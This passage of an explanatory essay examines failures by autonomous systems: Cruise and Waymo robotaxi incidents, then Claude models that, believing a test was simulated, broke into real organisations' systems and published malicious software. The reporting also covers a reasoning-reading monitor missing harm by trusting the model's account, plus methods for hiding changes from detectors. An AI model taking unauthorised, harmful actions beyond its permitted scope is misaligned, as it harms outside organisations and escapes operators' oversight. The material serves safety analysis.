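Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Its sensors detected the first car hitting the woman, and it slowed slightly just before it hit her too. She then dropped out of view of its lidar object-detection system, which measures distances with laser pulses. Carsifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent blamed for the dragging: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified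 which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

The software already handled pedestrians, collisions and pulling over, so it needed no new concept to avoid this. But the sensors no longer detected a person they had registered a moment earlier, and the taxi drove on as if the space were clear. A planner built on the open-world assumption would treat that space as unknown and require a check before the taxi moved.

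Such a check is worth a long wait. Suppose a car that stays stopped after a collision has a 1 per cent chance of causing another, minor crash, and one collision in 500 leaves a person under the car. Moving off without checking is then better only if dragging a person is less than five times as bad as a minor crash.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to a summary of the recall notice by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the fault was in the Collision Detection Subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the state gave was that the company, at a meeting the morning after an accident, had failed to disclose that its taxi had moved forward after the impact.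 The chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo: every car asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis generally recognised the dark lights. Their software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, though, a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

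This procedure wrongly assumed that somebody would answer promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This larger power cut caused cars all over the area to request help at the same time.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten workers can each answer two requests a minute. Cars rarely wait long if 15 requests arrive per minute, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five every minute and reaches 200 cars after 40 minutes. The next car to join will wait ten minutes and may block others while it waits.

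According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator, its cars detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

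*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped Waymo car was in the way of an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, so the second channel for human help was also overloaded. The agency believes its records leave out many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

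Evidence of a widespread power cut was available hours before the backlog. Cars had been reporting dark traffic lights since noon, and Waymo's own buildings lost power at about 3 p.m. But a sudden rise in requests did not trigger an internal alert, and a car approaching a dark light had no information that the whole district was without power. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the taxis were blocking one another, which is hard to sort out if remote workers deal with each car separately. Methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help, such as KnowNo, have the same limitation because they use one robot's uncertainty without accounting for how many others are asking.

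By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. With fewer requests, a car that misjudges a junction will sometimes cross it without anyone checking. Cars can also keep driving when they should stop. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways after some of the cars drove through construction zones.

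### Claude: a simulation that was real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find secret information hidden on a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about it. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident and analysed the first three much more closely in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

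The four models involved reached different conclusions about where they were:

| Model | What it concluded | Evidence against this | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Real websites, genuine security certificates and working protection against bots | Time ran out |
| An internal research model | It was in a sealed replica of the internet | Genuine certificates and, later, a real company's name | It recognised the company and stopped |
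| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Nobody had given it permission | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Signs, which it briefly considered, that they were unrelated | It used up its token budget |

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote of one website's defences, "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that if it was on the real internet, its plan to publish malicious software would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A language model's training data end before people use it, so the true date can look wrong to it. Mythos 5 published the software,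 and 15 real systems installed it. These probably all belonged to security companies that scan new software, but Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Some trust in the prompt was reasonable. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the prompt is right, and each independent observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten observations the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 that the internet is real. But if the model imagines a simulation that can reproduce anything, every observation fits both explanations equally well, so the odds never change.

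To measure how much context had affected the models' reading of the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each observation individually and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the observations to be real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1 per cent that way during the incident and had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation. For the internal research model, in the period when it was testing whether the internet was real, the corresponding figures were 66 and 31 per cent. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, since the copies were answering a direct question and had not read that they had no internet access, but the evidence was clear enough for the same model to recognise it as real.

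Recognising that the target might be real would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned the original route every time only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

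Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it was permitted to do, so a different kind of information changed its behaviour. It acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays, whether or not Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

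Anthropic therefore distinguishes two faults, biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to continue despite possible harm. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its tools for interpreting a network's internal activity found hints of unstated doubt in 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation. These tools can produce false explanations, so what the model "believed" remains uncertain.

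Anthropic accepts that testing the isolation beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The internal research model tested this at length but still reached the wrong conclusion in the original run and in 75 per cent of replays.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the records afterwards, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, however, since the monitor in the internal research model's run detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

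Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they take effect. Outside testers must also verify that the environment is isolated and that the task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model finds that the old statement is false.

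Newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test provides little evidence of what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

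### Why the same remedy would not work for all three

The errors had different sources. Cruise's software misclassified an event. Waymo's cars met a condition their designers had planned for, but on a scale the procedure could not handle. The Claude models started from a false premise their operator had supplied.

A rule of stopping when in doubt would have protected the woman under the Cruise taxi, but Waymo's cars followed such a rule and held up an ambulance. Asking a person might have helped in the Cruise case, if the car had stayed still until someone had looked at its camera images. It would have helped Mythos 5 less if the model had asked whether it was on the real internet, because the people running the test also believed it wasn't and would probably have said so. Asking what it was permitted to do would have worked better, because they could have told it to leave everything outside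 the exercise alone even without knowing that it could reach the real internet.

A richer vocabulary would not have made much difference either. The kitchen robot fails because it lacks a predicate, and these systems had no obvious gap of that kind. All of them could represent the fact that mattered, and the Claude models even stated it in words.

### What the cases can show about frequency

These cases came to light because they harmed or endangered outsiders, or because a company went looking for them. A taxi that misclassifies a collision and pulls over with nobody underneath makes the same error, but is unlikely to prompt an investigation. Because the three cases were chosen for their consequences, they can show that such failures happen and how they unfold, but not how common the failures are or which kind is most common.

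The companies' published counts don't settle this either. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and made 1,593 long stops, but the ratio of stops to crossings is not a failure rate, because some of the stops were unrelated to the lights. Waymo has not disclosed how many confirmations the cars requested or how many were necessary.

How often Claude has caused harm in this way depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent). That rate is nearly 5,000 times the first, but the Institute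 had deliberately given the model internet access, while Anthropic's search covered several models and many kinds of test, and looked for a narrower kind of harm. The Institute's rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 43 runs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This second search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. However, Claude might accept another Claude model's explanation that nothing was real, as the monitor did with Mythos 5.

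## Which errors in a model escape detection, and why?

A simple precaution, such as checking that a test environment was isolated, would have caught some of the errors in earlier examples. Other errors escape detection for reasons that apply to detectors in general. The right remedy depends on the reason, and collecting more data of the same kind often doesn't help.

### Errors that show too late or not at all

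An agent cannot detect an error by observation if it would have observed the same things without the error. Bollig's lecture notes on monitoring running systems, *Runtime Verification* (2026), define a fault as diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observer will eventually know that it has. The observer knows this when every course of events that fits its observations includes the fault.

Bollig gives four small systems as examples. They can be retold with a fridge whose cooling may fail while the kitchen robot sees only its display, which is normally green:

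| What the display does when the cooling fails | Can the robot detect the failure? |
|---|---|
| Stays green for one more step, then turns red for good | Yes, within two steps |
| Stays green for good | Never |
| Goes blank at that moment, then returns to green | Yes, if the robot is watching and remembers |
| Stays green for a while, then turns red for good | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

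If the display stays green permanently, the robot could watch it for years without learning whether its model is wrong, but it could find out by checking a thermometer once.

Detection also has to come early enough. *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune, 2008) calls a system safe diagnosable if the observer always detects the fault before the system does anything forbidden. If milk spoils six hours after a refrigerator fails and the display turns red after eight, the fault is diagnosable but not safe diagnosable. The paper also requires that the controller can still prevent the harm after the fault is detected. A robot fails this requirement if it feels a glass start to slip but closes its fingers too slowly to save it.

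An agent can often change what there is to observe. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) shows how to restrict a system's behaviour so that a hidden fault becomes diagnosable. For example, if a robot keeps opening a fridge all day, a bottle inside may be warm only because the door was open. If the robot keeps the door shut overnight and then touches a bottle, warmth suggests that the cooling has failed.

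All these analyses start from a model that already includes the fault. A designer can use them to find which known faults call for another sensor or a deliberate test, but they don't cover faults that nobody thought of. The only warning of such a fault may come from outside, such as a recall notice from the manufacturer.

### Errors about things the agent avoids

An agent's observations also depend on its actions. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes one consequence, called the hot stove effect. An agent that repeats actions that seem to work and avoids those that seem to fail will correct its overestimates, because it keeps testing them, but not its underestimates.

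Suppose the kitchen robot's usual grip works 75 per cent of the time and a new one works 90 per cent. The robot uses the new grip until its success rate drops below 75 per cent, then gives it up for good. A slip in any of the first three attempts is enough to make the robot give up the new grip, and the chance of at least one such slip is 27 per cent. If the new grip worked only half the time, the robot might overrate it after a lucky start, but it would keep using the grip and soon see the success rate fall. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that still choose the worse-looking option, but less often.

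WorldCloner lost only a shortcut by avoiding the harmless lava, but a gap in training data can be dangerous when the agent later does what the data left out. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained a model of a simulated car on drives that never hit an obstacle. The records covered the area around the obstacle well, but included only steering that kept the car safe there. The model learned to respond too weakly to steering, so it predicted much the same result for a safe turn and an unsafe one.

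Detectors that measure how familiar a prediction is can miss errors when the model underestimates the effect of unfamiliar actions. Suppose each extra degree of steering moves a car 10 cm, but the model predicts 2 cm. Five degrees beyond anything in the records, the prediction is wrong by 40 cm but lies only 10 cm from a familiar one, so a detector with a 15 cm threshold will accept it. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their tests near an obstacle, the average distance to familiar predictions stayed below the alarm threshold no matter how far they changed the steering. The predictions of networks in an ensemble sometimes moved closer together as the steering became less familiar, because all the networks underestimated its effect.

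Training can penalise a model whose predictions barely respond to commands in well-covered situations. This makes unfamiliar commands easier to detect, but it doesn't guarantee that the model predicts their results correctly. On a real robot that received random commands, the penalty raised the share of safe runs from 15 to 75 per cent with an ensemble-based filter, and from 90 per cent to all 50 runs with a density score. With a simulated car, the ensemble filter improved only from 38 to 44 per cent.

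Deliberate experiments would have filled the gap, but more drives of the same cautious kind would not have. Such experiments are easy to run when failure is harmless. The kitchen robot, for example, could try the rejected grip one time in twenty, over a cushion. A car cannot safely experiment near an obstacle, so the information has to come from a simulator or from records of other people's accidents.

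### Drift that adds up

Suppose a robot's wheels have worn, so it travels 1 cm less than predicted on every two-metre trip. It checks each trip with a camera and raises an alarm if the error exceeds 3 cm, but it works out its position by adding up the predicted distances. After 50 trips it is 50 cm from where its model places it, and no alarm has gone off. Random errors of 1 cm would partly cancel out and typically add up to about 7 cm. Even with a lower threshold, a slower drift could go undetected.

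The standard way to detect slow drift is to keep a running total of the errors, as CUSUM does. CUSUM subtracts an allowance from the total at each step, so if the average error after a change is smaller than the allowance, the total keeps falling back to zero and the change can go undetected. A smaller allowance catches slower drift but causes more false alarms unless the alarm level is raised.

More data helps here, though perhaps not soon enough. If the camera's measurements vary by 5 cm from trip to trip, the robot needs 225 trips before a constant error of 1 cm per trip stands out by three standard errors. By then the accumulated error is more than two metres. Halving the error per trip quadruples the number of trips needed.

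An agent that keeps updating its baseline for normal error can miss gradual drift. If it recalculates the baseline every week from the previous week's trips, gradual wear always looks normal. Adaptive conformal inference has a similar weakness, because it can keep its miss rate on target by widening its prediction intervals. Designers who use it should also monitor the width of those intervals.

The most effective way to detect gradual drift is to check the model's estimate against a fixed reference that the drift does not affect. If worn wheels have put a robot's estimated position off by 50 cm, comparing that estimate with a mark at a known position on the floor reveals the whole error in a single measurement. Counting wheel turns would not reveal it, because the wear distorts that measurement in the same way as the prediction.

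### Growing certain of the wrong model

Suppose dry and wet cups arrive at random in equal numbers, and the robot picks up dry ones successfully 95 per cent of the time and wet ones 50 per cent of the time. Its overall success rate is 72.5 per cent. Its model has no "wet", and it considers only two hypotheses: every pick has a 60 per cent chance of success, or every pick has a 90 per cent chance. After 145 successes in 200 picks, the record is far more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second:

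(0.6 / 0.9)^145 × (0.4 / 0.1)^55 ≈ 38 million

A robot that started with even odds now favours the 60 per cent hypothesis by about 38 million to 1, although both hypotheses are wrong. Another 200 picks with the same results would raise the odds to more than a million billion to 1.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, growing data confine such beliefs to a particular set of hypotheses. The set may contain more than one hypothesis, and the beliefs need not settle within it. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which belief concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average advantage, in log probability, that the true process has over a hypothesis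 in predicting each observation. Here the divergence is 0.034 for the 60 per cent hypothesis and 0.121 for the 90 per cent one.

More data gradually outweighs poorly chosen starting beliefs, but it generally can't make up for a wrong model (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review). One remedy is to give each observation less weight by raising its probability to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, the odds of 38 million to 1 shrink to about 6,200 to 1. The robot is less overconfident, but it still favours the same wrong hypothesis.

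A learner may not even settle on the nearest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data in which half the points were scattered around a flat line and the other half lay at one spot exactly on it. Their model wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere, much as the robot's model assumes that all cups are equally likely to slip. The flat line was the best description available, but as the data grew, Bayes' rule put most of the weight on increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly. Giving each observation less weight, by raising its likelihood to a power (about 0.4 in one example), largely fixed the problem. They leave open how often it occurs with real data.

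A predictive check, like Coltrane's statistical tests, compares the favoured hypothesis with the data instead of with its rivals. If every pick had a 60 per cent chance of success, the robot should expect 120 successes in 200 picks, with a standard deviation of about 7. It would get 145 or more by chance less than once in 5,000 sets of 200 picks, so a robot that records 145 can tell that the favoured hypothesis is wrong, even though the alternative fits the data worse.

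If the robot can consider any success rate, it will settle on 72.5 per cent. The model will then predict 145 successes, so a check on the overall rate will pass without revealing the difference between wet and dry cups. Separate counts would have shown about 95 successes in 100 for one group and 50 in 100 for the other. The model predicts 72.5 for each, so both counts would have been five standard deviations from that figure.

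The robot can keep separate counts only if it records something related to wetness. Otherwise, it has to try the same cups more than once, as in the test for state aliasing. If it tries each of 200 cups twice, the model predicts matching results for about 120 cups, but the robot should see them for about 140. The robot would detect the error sooner if it had a moisture sensor or if a person mentioned the water.

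Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that when agents' actions affect what they observe, those actions do not always converge. Suppose the robot with two hypotheses takes only dry cups from the shelf when it favours 60 per cent, and also clears the dishwasher when it favours 90. Handling only dry cups makes it more confident in 90 per cent, and handling the mixture makes it more confident in 60, so it keeps switching.

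### Why no detector works for every change

A detector with a tolerable false-alarm rate must accept most normal cases. If a change produces only cases like those, the detector will miss it. A detector can therefore be powerful against some changes but not all.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 work on when a program can learn to detect novel cases from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the number of normal examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any available classifier could achieve. This must hold for every combination of normal and novel cases under consideration. They prove that if all combinations are possible, detection is learnable only for trivial sets of classifiers.

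The proof uses a condition that learnability requires. If α is the share of novel cases, then for every α

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal cases + α × lowest error on novel cases

Suppose dry cups always look dull, while wet ones look dull half the time and shiny otherwise. Accepting every cup gives no errors on dry cups, and rejecting every cup gives no errors on wet ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single classifier can be right about all the dull cups, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. The best policy is to accept dull cups if half of all cups are wet, but to reject them if 90 per cent are. A robot trained only on dry cups has the same data in both situations, so it can't tell which policy to use.

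Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem, which shows that detection can be unlearnable even when normal and novel cases never overlap. It applies to classifiers of limited complexity (finite VC dimension) that can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. Detection can be learnable under narrower conditions, for instance if there are finitely many possible inputs and the classifiers can divide them in almost any way. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

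Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they prove that detection is learnable if a known minimum distance separates novel cases from normal ones, although the number of examples needed may have no fixed limit. Suppose every foreign object in the kitchen differs in weight from every normal one by more than 50 grams. If the robot accepts only objects within 50 grams of a normal one it has weighed, it will never accept a foreign object, and weighing more normal objects will make its false alarms rarer.

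More data can help once the robot's sensors can distinguish the two kinds of case, like wet cups and dry ones. A camera image may not show the difference, in which case the robot needs a different sensor, such as a touch sensor.

### Do common detectors measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built on image classifiers measure the wrong thing. Some measure whether the network's internal features are unusual, and others measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. In one test, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from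 its features. The AUC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't solve this problem. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a model would have no epistemic uncertainty about how to tell them apart, but it could still encounter an aeroplane. In a small experiment with a related method, detection got worse as normal training data increased. Density scores measure how common an input is among normal cases, but the best decision also depends on how common it is among novel cases, which nobody has seen. When the researchers deliberately made a density model fit the normal data less well, it detected novel images better.

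Broader training helps, as Li and colleagues agree, but even the largest network they tested had an error of more than 5 per cent on a difficult set of images. They attribute this to features that don't distinguish normal from novel. Some reported failures have a simpler cause. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one to a benchmark that included a class from the training data among its "novel" images. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911.

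*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, offers a way to tell whether catching missed cases requires a better detector or different features from the network. It trains a simple classifier on the network's features, using labelled examples of normal and novel cases. On some tasks this classifier reached an AUC of 0.7 to 1 while a leading detector stayed near 0.5 or 0.6, so the features contained information that a better detector might use. On others both were near 0.5, so the network would have to supply different features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains how such information can get lost. When a network is trained only on medical images, nothing in the training preserves the features that mark an image as medical. Using features from a more broadly trained network solved the problem in the paper's tests.

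Sample novelties are of limited use for tuning a detector. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that detectors tuned on certain collections of novel images became better at recognising those collections, but not ones kept out of the tuning. No detector is a safe default, either. In a comparison across 17 kinds of image, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the method with the best average failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while the method with the best worst case did badly on two other collections.

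Detection also depends on which features the network has learned to use. HYDRA missed the orange bird because it looked like a red one, but resemblance can also make an anomaly easier to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with a classifier trained on red skin lesions, one detector's AUC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink marks on the skin than for black ones. Most of the 40 methods tested did worse on anomalies that did not resemble what the classifier was trained to recognise.

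### When somebody hides the change

A person who wants to hide a change from a robot can study its detector and pick a change that it misses. Accidental changes, such as a worn wheel or a wet cup, do not depend on how the robot checks for them. A gap in detection that would rarely matter by chance can therefore become the most serious one when someone exploits it deliberately.

Bollig treats concealment as the opposite of diagnosis. An event is opaque if an observer can never know that it happened, because everything the observer sees is also consistent with the event not having happened. The fridge with the permanently green display creates this situation by accident, but somebody who controls what the robot sees can create it on purpose. More data from the same source then doesn't help, and may make the robot more confident in a false model. That person could also cause so many false alarms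 that the robot's owners start to ignore real ones.

Someone who deliberately deceives a robot will find it hard to keep the false evidence consistent. Each independent sensor gives them something else to falsify, and unpredictable checks are harder to prepare for. Suppose somebody has replaced 20 jars in a storeroom, and the robot opens each jar with a probability of one in ten. The robot has only a 12 per cent chance of missing all 20. If the person knew in advance which jars the robot would open, they could leave those alone, and the same number of checks would find nothing. A call to the supplier could also reveal the switch, as long as whoever replaced the jars has no control over the answer.
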